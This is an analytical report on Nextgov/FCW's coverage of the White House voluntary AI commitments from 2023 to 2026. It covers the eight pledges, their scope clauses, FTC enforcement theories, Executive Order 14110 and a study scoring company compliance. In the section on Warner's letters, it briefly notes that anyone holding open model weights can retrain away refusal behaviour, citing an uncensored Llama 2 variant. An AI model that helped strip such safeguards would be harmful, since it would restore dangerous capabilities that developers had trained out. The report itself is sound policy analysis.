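# Nextgov/FCW's coverage of the White House voluntary AI commitments, 2023 to 2026

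## July 2023: what seven companies promised and how it was presented

The voluntary commitments are eight pledges about the safety, security and labelling of artificial intelligence that AI companies made to the White House under President Joe Biden. Seven companies made them first, on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The pledges set no penalty for breaking them. Congress had not passed a law regulating the most capable AI models, and the administration wanted the pledges in place while it drafted an executive order and talked to Congress about legislation.

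Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on US federal technology, has reported on the pledges since that summer. Its owner is GovExec, a news and marketing company whose customers are government leaders and contractors, and its *About* page describes its audience as the "federal IT community". FCW began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal computing, and Nextgov started in 2008 with more of a focus on emerging technology. The two competed directly until GovExec bought FCW and a third title in September 2021, according to Washington Technology's *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations* (2023). In May 2023, two months before the pledges, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023), in *Combining FCW and Nextgov*, told readers that the two titles would merge because splitting the federal technology community between them served neither readers nor customers. In November 2024, GovExec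 (2024) announced that it had merged the Nextgov/FCW team with that of Route Fifty, its title on state and local government.

### The eight pledges

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a White House document, contains the text of the pledges, grouped under safety, security and trust. Each pledge has a one-sentence heading followed by a paragraph or more of detail. The detail is often narrower than the heading, so someone who reads only the heading may think the companies promised more than they did.

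Pledge 1 is on red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. A company must develop a testing regime, using its own staff and independent experts, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". It must pay significant attention to five areas:

- whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop or use
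- whether it can help someone find or exploit software vulnerabilities
- what it can do once connected to other systems and tools, including physical ones
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

This pledge is about as specific on subject matter as the document gets, but it leaves procedure largely undefined. It sets no minimum amount of testing, does not define a "major" release, and includes no test result that would oblige a company to hold a model back. The duty to make products safe before the public gets them appears in the document's introduction, but the pledge has no deadline. Companies also commit to research on AI safety, including how to interpret a model's decision-making.

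Under pledge 2, on information sharing, a company must establish or join a forum for developing common safety standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Outsiders can check whether a company has done that. Members "can" use the forum to exchange information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but no company has to report any particular finding to anyone, including the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched a body of this kind, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement.

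Pledge 3 concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. A company must restrict access to employees whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. These are recognisable security practices, but the company only has to protect the weights as well as it protects its most valuable trade secrets, so one with poor security overall could comply without improving it. The pledge also covers only unreleased weights, so a company that publishes its weights on purpose does not break it. The pledge was meant to address the risk of theft. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, cites warnings from senior US officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, that adversaries such as China might try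 to steal leading companies' models.

Pledge 4 is easy to check. A company must offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses in its AI systems, or add those systems to a bug bounty programme it already runs. The pledge sets no minimum reward and no deadline for fixing the weaknesses people find.

The labelling pledge, number 5, has the most technical detail and the most loopholes. A company must develop "robust" ways for people to tell that audio or visual content came from AI. It may use watermarking, which embeds a detectable signal of origin in the content, or provenance data, which is attached to a file and records where it came from and how it was made, or both. The label must identify the service or model but need not identify the user, and the company must also build a tool for checking whether its system made a given piece of content. Content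 that nobody would mistake for reality is exempt, as are things like the default voices of AI assistants. The pledge covers only systems that a company introduces after its watermarking system is ready, and it sets no deadline for that. It also doesn't cover text, so an AI-written essay, phishing email or fake news article needs no label, even though ChatGPT, the best-known AI product of the day, produced text.

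Pledge 6 requires a public report with every significant new release within scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The main qualification is that companies need publish only the information about dangerous capabilities that is "responsible to publicly disclose", and they decide what that is. TIME pointed out at the time that companies had to report risks such as bias or inappropriate use but did not have to eliminate them.

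The last two pledges are close to statements of good will. In pledge 7, the companies promise to prioritise research on societal risks and "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. In pledge 8, they agree to support the development of advanced AI for problems such as climate change, cancer and cyber threats, and to back training for students and workers. Neither pledge specifies an amount, a date or a product, and any company that builds AI would find pledge 8 hard to break.

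OpenAI republished the full text on its site with a statement from Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the policy debate. That phrase fairly describes the bounties, the content-checking tools and the public reports, but it overstates how specific the research pledges were.

### Which models, and for how long

Two short clauses before the list limit its scope. Under the scope clause, any pledge that mentions particular models covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the frontier being the most capable level available at the time. The White House's examples of models to surpass were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Those pledges do not cover the example models themselves,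 because the White House counted all of them as already released.

The words "in scope" or "within scope" appear in five of the eight pledges: those on red-teaming, the security of model weights, bounties, labelling and public reports. They do not appear in the pledges on information sharing, societal research and society's greatest challenges. The limit therefore applies to all the definite commitments except the duty to join a forum, while the vaguest pledges cover everything a company does.

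Under the text of the commitments, if one of the seven companies had released a new chatbot model in August 2023 that was somewhat weaker than GPT-4, it would not have had to red-team it. The heading of the red-teaming pledge refers to "models or systems" without limit, but the duty to test covers only new models that are more powerful overall than everything already released. For the same reason, the company would not have had to offer a bounty or publish a report for the model. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would also have been exempt, as would a specialised model that beat GPT-4 at chemistry but trailed it overall, even though chemical weapons are among the risks that the pledge singles out. Companies could still test such models, and some, including OpenAI, already used red teams before the pledges.

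Releases after that summer are harder to judge because "current" has two possible meanings. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and more models cross it as the technology improves. If it refers to the day of each release, only a model that beats all its rivals is covered. The named examples make the fixed threshold the more natural reading, but the wording allows either. There is also no measure of "overall" power, and nobody is responsible for assessing it.

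In the one-sentence duration clause, the companies say they "intend" the pledges to remain in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues come into force". The clause sets no expiry date, so without such regulations the pledges continue indefinitely. But because the companies state only an intention, one that changed its mind would breach no term of the document. The clause also doesn't limit the regulations to American ones, and the European Union was already negotiating AI rules.

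### How the White House presented the pledges

In the commitments document, the administration called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing AI's risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. It also issued a fact sheet that day, which is reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI governance documents. In the fact sheet, the administration emphasized speed, saying that the companies had chosen to act immediately while it prepared an executive order, and that bipartisan legislation would follow. The White House had consulted 20 other countries and also wanted an international framework. Its best-known description of the pledges, "one immediate step and an important bridge to government action", appeared two months later in *Biden-Harris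 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The July fact sheet is shorter than the document and makes broader claims. In it, the companies promise internal and external security testing before they release an AI system, with no mention of a threshold. They also promise to ensure that users know when "content" is AI-generated, without limiting this to audio or visual content. The fact sheet omits the scope and duration clauses. Anyone who read only the fact sheet would have concluded that outsiders would test every new AI system from these companies and that AI-written text would be labeled.

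Officials also described more outside checking than the text of the commitments supports. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said in an interview published by TIME that the companies "can't grade their own homework". A senior official told reporters that the White House was building external monitoring into some of the agreements, according to Federal News Network. The document does include outsiders as expert red-teamers and bounty hunters, but they examine the models, and nobody is responsible for checking whether a company kept its pledges. The company organises the red-teaming, writes the report and decides what is safe to publish. Zients was more careful in WFDD's public-radio segment *White House and big tech companies release commitments managing AI*, where he called the pledges "a good start, but it's just a start" and said that the key was implementation.

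The briefings contained modest claims about how much would change. Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* cites an official as saying that some companies already used red teams and that the pledges should bring all of them to similar practices, while also "pushing the envelope".

### What readers learned

Searches have found no Nextgov/FCW report from the day of the announcement. The outlet's earliest available account of the pledges is a paragraph in *Lawmaker pushes AI companies for more safety and security commitments*, from August 2023. The paragraph lists a watermarking system for AI-generated content, public reporting on systems' capabilities and limitations, and internal and external security testing before release. It summarizes the fact sheet accurately but has the same gaps, since it refers to watermarking for "content" in general and testing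 for models in general. It does not mention the security of model weights, which one might expect to interest federal technology readers.

Nextgov/FCW's sibling title, Washington Technology, did cover the announcement itself. *7 tech companies agree to White House’s new trustworthy AI commitments* (2023) correctly reported that the labelling would apply to audio and visual content, and quoted an official who conceded that there was "technical work to be done" on watermarks and that legislation would be critical. But it also stated that internal and external audits would confirm whether the companies were complying, and the commitments document includes no such audits.

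By contrast, O'Brien and Miller (2023) wrote near the top of their Associated Press report, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that the pledges "don't detail who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable", which is the better reading of the text. They quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges, and reported critics' fears that regulation would favour rich incumbents. They did not mention the commitments on securing model weights and sharing information between companies.

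In FedScoop, another outlet that covers federal technology, *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* mentioned the model weights and the insider-threat programmes but not the public reports. It noted "growing skepticism" about voluntary measures in one sentence, without naming a sceptic, and gave much more room to statements from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Both FedScoop and Washington Technology described weights as something used to train AI systems, but weights are the product of training, which is why a thief would want them.

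None of these announcement reports mentioned the scope clause, so readers of FedScoop, the Associated Press and Washington Technology could not learn from them that the testing pledge did not cover any model then on the market. Nextgov/FCW's August article revealed the limit only through its main subject, Senator Mark Warner's demand that the companies extend their pledges to "less capable models".

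## August and September 2023: the dispute over scope and enforcement

Senator Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the July pledges but thought they covered too few models and too few companies. On August 16, 2023, he wrote to thirteen AI chief executives to ask for more, and Nextgov/FCW focused its August article on those letters. Meanwhile, lawyers and advocacy groups argued about whether anyone could enforce the existing pledges.

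### Warner's letters

Senator Mark Warner wrote first to President Biden, in a letter his office released on July 24 with *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). He wanted the administration to get the pledges extended to less capable models and secure new "consumer-facing" commitments against the most serious abuses. He also wanted a strategy for handling security threats. Leading AI companies had confided that they would not know how best to report a suspected break-in to their networks, or foreign actors using their tools to write malware or mislead voters. The information-sharing pledge leaves this practical gap because it names no government office to receive such reports.

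In August, Warner (2023) put the first two requests directly to the seven signatories in nearly identical letters. The abuses he listed were non-consensual intimate images (including child sexual abuse material), social scoring (rating people on their behaviour), real-time facial recognition where no legal safeguards apply, and help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical agents. He suggested that companies prevent these abuses through development practices, licence terms and monitoring after release. The model-specific pledges cover only generative models, which facial recognition and social scoring generally don't depend on. Extending the pledges to weaker models would therefore have done little to prevent either.

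The other six letters went to companies that had not signed: Scale AI, Apple, Stability AI, Midjourney, Databricks and Mistral AI. Warner told each company he had hoped it would participate. He asked whether it was talking to the administration about joining, whether it already did some or all of what the pledges describe and, if not, whether it would commit to doing so. He also asked whether it would promise to prevent the abuses on his list, and what else it thought voluntary commitments should include.

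Warner wrote that less capable models are also open to misuse, security compromise and proliferation. He argued for covering them mainly because more people use them, so they can produce the most frequent cases of misuse and compromise. The July threshold suits a concern about new models that can do something dangerous no earlier model could, but a phishing campaign needs only a model that is good enough and easy to get. Warner's office noted in July that researchers had already shown prominent products producing credible misinformation, malware and sophisticated phishing messages, and the pledges on testing and reporting exempted every product then on the market.

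He was also worried about open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had raised the same problem in July in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023), an almost line-by-line commentary on the White House announcement. Paul Scharre called the statement that companies would release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered" a "gaping hole". Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Tim Fist explained that even if a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can train it further to bring the behaviour back. Testing before release matters more for open-source models because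 the developer cannot take them back.

Fist agreed that regulating narrow, specialised systems would be important, but thought it nearly impossible to secure voluntary commitments from everyone who could build one. The seven signatories could still have extended the pledges to their own smaller models, as Warner requested. But the other six letters could have had only a limited effect, since six more signatures would still have left out most makers of less capable systems.

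Nextgov/FCW's report on the letters was mostly accurate. It named all six companies that had not signed, reproduced the list of abuses and noted that Warner had made similar requests to the White House. However, it wrote that companies "need to" extend the pledges, when Warner only "strongly" encouraged them to. More seriously, it did not explain why he thought less capable models were risky, which left readers little basis for judging whether he was right. It also left out his question about whether the six companies were already in talks with the administration.

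### What pledges can do, according to Venkatasubramanian

The only outside expert in the article was Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-authored the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights while working at the White House science office. In an email to Nextgov/FCW, he wrote that such pledges do some good when they "help shift the culture in the tech industry" towards better ways of governing, building, evaluating and using AI systems. On that view, signing a pledge does little by itself. A pledge to do what a company already does would not change that company, but it might bring a less careful competitor up to the same standard.

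He wanted commitments to go beyond "a narrow safety and security framing" and include civil rights, civil liberties and access to vital services. The pledges are slightly broader than that phrase suggests, since they include testing and reporting on bias, but they don't mention access to services.

Venkatasubramanian also thought commitments should reach any organisation whose systems affect people's lives. That is hard to do with a voluntary scheme, since a small firm selling tenant-screening software may have no reason to sign. He wrote that the broader system of governance would need legislation, executive action, regulation and new technical work. No one in the article discussed whether existing law could make the seven companies keep their commitments.

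### Could anyone enforce the pledges?

Deccan Herald's report on the September round, *White House says 8 more companies have pledged to make AI safe*, described the companies' measures as "not regulations" and "not enforced by the government". The pledges had no enforcement mechanism, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored the companies' compliance, found that nobody had created a mechanism even to monitor it. But breaking a pledge that carries no penalty can still violate a general law against misleading consumers.

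The law firm Kelley Drye made this argument four days after the July announcement, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). The relevant law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it.

The argument starts with the companies' public promises. Senior officials from all seven companies affirmed the pledges at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI also wrote about them on their own websites. The FTC can act on promises that a company makes to consumers in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, including promises to follow voluntary principles.

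Next, the company has to break its promise. Kelley Drye thought at least two pledges were specific enough to act on immediately: testing models for the listed risks, and reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations. A company that released a model clearly more powerful than anything on the market, and published nothing about its limitations or safety testing, would break the reporting pledge. If it also kept telling customers that it honoured the White House commitments, the FTC could cite that as a false statement.

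The FTC would then have to show that the statement was deceptive. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material, meaning roughly that it matters to consumers' decisions, and is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper on AI products that do not work, points out that the agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived. According to Kelley Drye, the FTC also considers the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary person. That could weaken the protection companies get from the scope clause, because few consumers would guess that a promise to test "AI systems" excluded every existing one. However, the broad wording came from the White House fact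 sheet, so the FTC would probably need similar language from the company itself.

If the FTC won a case, it would first get an order to stop the practice. The FTC cannot impose fines under Section 5 itself, but *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* describes how it often settles cases with long-term consent decrees, which let it monitor a company and fine it for later violations. States have "virtually identical" powers under their own consumer protection laws, according to Kelley Drye.

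The FTC has policed voluntary schemes before. It brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two defunct programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States, and in 2014 it approved final settlements with fourteen companies over Safe Harbor. It has also challenged claims to follow the advertising industry's self-regulatory principles. These cases are good precedents for action against a company that falsely says it is complying with the White House pledges, but weaker ones for action against a company that has not yet done what it pledged, because most of the pledges are promises of future action with no deadline.

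The most obvious obstacle to enforcement is vague wording. Kelley Drye conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies wiggle room, and it is hard to see how the FTC could prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" research on societal risks. Even the red-teaming commitment, one of the clearer ones, sets no minimum amount of testing.

It would also be difficult to show that some of the promises mattered to consumers. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer protects the model weights, although a promise to test for dangerous behaviour might influence a parent or a business customer. In comments on a 2026 FTC proposal about ideological bias in AI systems, the International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major AI providers tell consumers and concluded that the agency might lack a viable basis for enforcement. In a case over the pledges,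 the FTC would also have to prove that a company made a material promise likely to mislead reasonable people.

The FTC would also have to be willing to act. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency has warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". This warning fits the Kelley Drye argument well, but a pledge to the White House may not count as a commitment to customers until the company repeats it to them.

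Searches have found no case that the FTC has brought over the White House pledges. Its AI cases have tended to be about what a product can do. Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* describes one against Workado, which settled allegations that it had made false or misleading claims about its product's performance. The FTC's 2026 proposal goes further, arguing that a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims (FTC, 2026). As evidence of what consumers have been led to expect, the agency quotes AI companies' own marketing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). All but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and the exception is another case about exaggerated capabilities, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT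 + DECEIVE?* (2026). The proposal suggests that the FTC will stretch deception law for subjects that interest its leaders, which so far have not included broken safety pledges.

A state may test the broader idea first. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", along with its advertisements and social media posts, and alleges that the product is neither safe nor reliable. These are only allegations, but they show why a company's marketing is easier to sue over than its pledges to a president, because the marketing was addressed to the people who use the product.

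"Not enforced by the government" therefore accurately describes what has happened since 2023, but it does not mean the pledges were unenforceable. The FTC could plausibly have acted against a company that advertised its compliance and then plainly failed to test a covered model or report on it. The agency would have had a much weaker case on most of the other pledges.

### A first step, or a substitute for law

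The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wanted rules written for AI, not just a general law against deception. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald called on Congress and federal regulators to set "meaningful, enforceable guardrails" to make AI fair and transparent and to protect privacy and civil rights. She said EPIC and the administration agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough, and the White House's plans for legislation support her claim.

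Supporters of the pledges wanted binding rules too. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported the pledges and singled out red-teaming for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about risks. The organisation hoped that the pledges would lead to "binding and detailed commitments". At CNAS, Scharre called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Fist thought they were meaningful because the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier models. He wanted companies to have a way to prove that they had met each commitment, especially on security, where a measure that exists on paper may be far too weak in practice.

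The disagreement was mainly about how useful the pledges were in the meantime, and less about whether to legislate. Their usefulness depends on which harms one has in mind. If the main danger is a future model that helps someone build a weapon, a promise from seven companies to test for it covers a large part of the problem. EPIC and Venkatasubramanian were concerned with discrimination by systems already in use, and the pledges offer little on that beyond research and reporting.

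In GovAI's analysis, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien focused more on what the companies had left undecided. The companies had not explained how they would decide whether to open-source a model, a question on which Meta and most of the others differed, or how test results would affect a release. Ee and O'Brien asked whether senior staff would have to see the results before approving a release, and whether outside experts would test the final model or an earlier version that might change during further training. They also saw a possible benefit that other commentators had missed: White House backing for information sharing might ease fears that antitrust law would prevent rival companies from cooperating on safety.

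They left open whether the pledges would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Companies that have publicly accepted a duty to test their models will find it harder to call the same duty unworkable when it appears in a bill. But a list of promises from the largest developers also gives lawmakers a reason to wait. Both possibilities appear in Warner's letters. He treated the pledges as a minimum to build on and wrote that responsibility "ultimately lies with Congress", but he asked for more pledges in the interim.

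### The September round

On September 12, 2023, eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and chief of staff Jeff Zients hosted them at the White House. In a statement quoted by CNN (2023), Zients said the administration was "pulling every lever we have" to manage AI's risks while harnessing its benefits. Scale AI and Stability AI had received Warner's letters less than four weeks earlier. The letters may have helped persuade them to sign, but the two companies could already have been negotiating with the administration. Of the other four companies he wrote to, only Apple signed later.

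The eight companies signed a slightly different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), in which the biggest change was to the scope clause. In July, the model-specific pledges applied to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. In September, they applied to models more powerful overall than the signing company's own "most advanced model". The new wording makes sense for companies like Salesforce and Adobe, which might never have built a model more powerful than GPT-4 and so might never have had one to test under the July text.

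The change does not always widen coverage. The table compares the September text with the July text using a hypothetical score for a model's overall power, with GPT-4 at 100. The comparison is based on reading the July threshold as fixed at the level of summer 2023.

| Company's best model so far | New model | July text | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | Not covered | Covered |
| 60 | 55 | Not covered | Not covered |
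| 130 | 110 | Covered | Not covered |

In the first row, a model well below the frontier now counts, which is part of what Warner wanted. In the second, a company's smaller and cheaper models remain exempt, which falls far short of what he wanted because those are often the models that spread most widely. In the third, a company can release a model better than GPT-4 without testing it, as long as it has already built a stronger one. The White House presented September as a second round of commitments from eight companies, so the original seven appear to have stayed under the July wording.

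The other changes mostly give companies more discretion. The September text adds a sentence recognising that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI. Companies need to give significant attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contracts. Some of these changes were reasonable for a more varied group, but a company that wanted to withhold information could now also cite a contract with a customer. Wang and colleagues argue that the commitments still fitted some signatories badly, since a pledge to protect model weights means little to a company that largely does not develop models. The remaining six pledges kept their July wording.

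Repeated searches have found no Nextgov/FCW report on the September round. Its competitor FedScoop covered the announcement in *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. General news outlets also covered it, although the Deccan Herald left Meta off its list of companies that had signed in July.

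## October 2023 to 2025: federal testing begins and the pledges are scored

On October 30, 2023, seven weeks after the second group of companies joined the pledges, President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI. One section of the order turned parts of the pledges into legal duties for developers of the largest models. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

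### What the executive order made compulsory

The order told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly trained models that are very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be. The reports had to cover:

- plans for training such models, and how the company protects the training process
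- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company has done to meet safety objectives

The second and third items correspond to the pledges on weight security and red-teaming. The order also went further than the information-sharing pledge, which didn't require companies to tell the government anything.

But these were mainly duties to report. A company with weak protection for its model weights could comply by describing that protection accurately. Until NIST published guidance on testing, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to hand over. Once NIST published its guidance,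 companies would have to report how their models performed in tests based on it, which comes closer to a duty to test. The law firm Covington, in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), described the order as requiring red-teaming as well as reporting, which fits this later stage better than the first.

The order also replaced the vague "overall more powerful" test with numerical thresholds. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold. Covington expected the duties might not affect most AI systems, so the order did little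 about the less capable models that worried Senator Warner.

The other pledges stayed voluntary. The order did not require companies to label anything, and its first step on labelling was to direct Commerce to report on the available standards and techniques. It also did not require bounties or public reports. Companies had to send their test results to the government, which could keep them confidential.

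The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority to issue parts of the order.

In July 2024, eleven months after Warner wrote to it, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the voluntary commitments. The White House announced this in a progress report on the order, calling the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" and saying that agencies had completed every task on time. FedScoop pointed out that the agencies had not made all of that work public.

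### The AI Safety Institute gets access to models

On August 29, 2024, NIST announced that its AI Safety Institute, the testing body set up after the executive order, had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, the institute would preview "major new models" before their public release and have ongoing access to them. It planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* adds that the institute and the companies would also research ways to evaluate and reduce risks.

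The agreements went well beyond the 2023 pledges because they let government staff examine the model themselves. Under the red-teaming pledge, a company chooses its own outside testers, and under the executive order, the government could read the results of a company's tests. The agreements were much closer to the outside checking that officials had described in July 2023. In *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, FedScoop likewise judged that the agreements "go deeper" than the pledges.

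The agreements covered only two of the sixteen signatories, and the announcement gave the institute no power to delay a release. FedScoop noted that the British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute.

The most useful detail in Nextgov/FCW's article is that NIST would not share the memorandums of understanding, which a spokesperson attributed to "commercial sensitivities". Neither NIST's announcement nor FedScoop's report mentions this. Without the documents, outsiders could not tell how long the institute would have with a model, whether it would test the final version, or what would happen if it found a dangerous capability. Release dates and technical details are plausibly sensitive, but it is harder to see why a company would need to keep general rules on these points secret.

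The article doesn't mention the voluntary commitments, although NIST's announcement described the evaluations as building on them. It quotes the institute's director and OpenAI's chief executive, who both welcomed the agreements, but no independent expert. OpenAI and Anthropic later renegotiated their agreements under the Trump administration.

### After the 2024 election

Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order. After he won the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep the pledges. Only three clearly said yes, according to its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Inflection said its commitments remained, Scale AI said it intended "to follow through", and Nvidia said its position had not changed.

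OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent statements that did not answer the question. OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration and pointed to two posts by Sam Altman, one of them congratulating Trump. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article includes no reply from the other seven: Google, Meta, Apple, Adobe, Cohere, Palantir and Stability AI.

A vague answer isn't evidence that a company planned to drop its safety work, because companies had an obvious reason not to publicly back a Biden programme just before Trump took office. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected less pressure on companies to be open about that work. Trivedi's prediction matters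 more for the pledges, because outsiders could judge whether companies kept most of them only by what the companies chose to publish.

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. It was one of 78 items on a list in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The revocation removed the basis for requiring developers of the largest models to report their training plans, weight security and test results. Trump told two of his advisers to review the actions agencies had taken under the order and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate, rather than cancelling them all automatically.

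The pledges remained in place after the order ended, as Wang and colleagues note, but there was now even less of the federal regulation meant to replace them.

### How the compliance study turned pledges into points

By then Wang and colleagues had begun the most thorough check of the companies' behaviour. They divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken from the text of the commitments, and scored all sixteen companies on them. A company's total is the percentage of items it satisfied. Two of the four researchers independently scored every item for every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. All four then settled the rest by discussion.

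The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves by December 31, 2024, and excluded leaks and news reports. For items about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

For example, the first pledge's heading commits companies to internal testing in areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. To earn the point for internal red-teaming, a company must publicly distinguish its internal testing from its external testing, and its internal tests must cover all three areas. OpenAI earned the point because its published report on o1 documents internal tests in all three. Salesforce had reported 19 internal exercises but did not earn it, because the researchers found no evidence that the exercises covered those areas. The point is worth a third of a company's red-teaming score and a thirtieth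 of its total score.

The researchers may not have applied this test evenly. They justified giving Amazon the point by saying that its staff manually red-team its systems, without mentioning the three areas. Many of the items require such judgement, so a difference of a few percentage points between two companies means little.

### The scores

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 items. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53.3% in the results, although the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference paper gives 54% and other versions give 52% or 53%.

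The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's businesses fit the pledges better. Signing two months earlier can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. Inflection's score also supports the business-fit explanation, because it signed in July but scored only 36.7%, while the other six July signatories averaged 74.4%. Those six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership earned each of them two points for information sharing, but without those two items they would still lead the other ten companies by about 30 percentage points.

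The pledges varied even more than the companies did:

| Pledge | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling of audio and visual content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Bounties for finding weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% (17% without Palantir's automatic points) |

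Because every item counts equally, the pledge on public reports has more than three times the weight of the pledge on bounties in the overall average. If each pledge counted equally instead, the average would be 49%.

The labelling score is inflated because the researchers automatically gave full marks to eight companies whose flagship models did not produce audio or images. The eight whose models did produce such content averaged about 84%, so labelling was still a strength, helped by shared industry standards for provenance data. Apple was the exception, with a score of zero. It had announced plans to label AI-generated images but had not yet shown that it was doing so.

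Automatic points also affect the comparison between the two groups. The researchers gave 36 in all, including three to Palantir for weight security because they did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Leaving out all the automatically scored items lowers the overall average to just under 50%. The July average barely changes, at 68%, but the September average falls to 38%, because most of the companies that received automatic points had signed in September.

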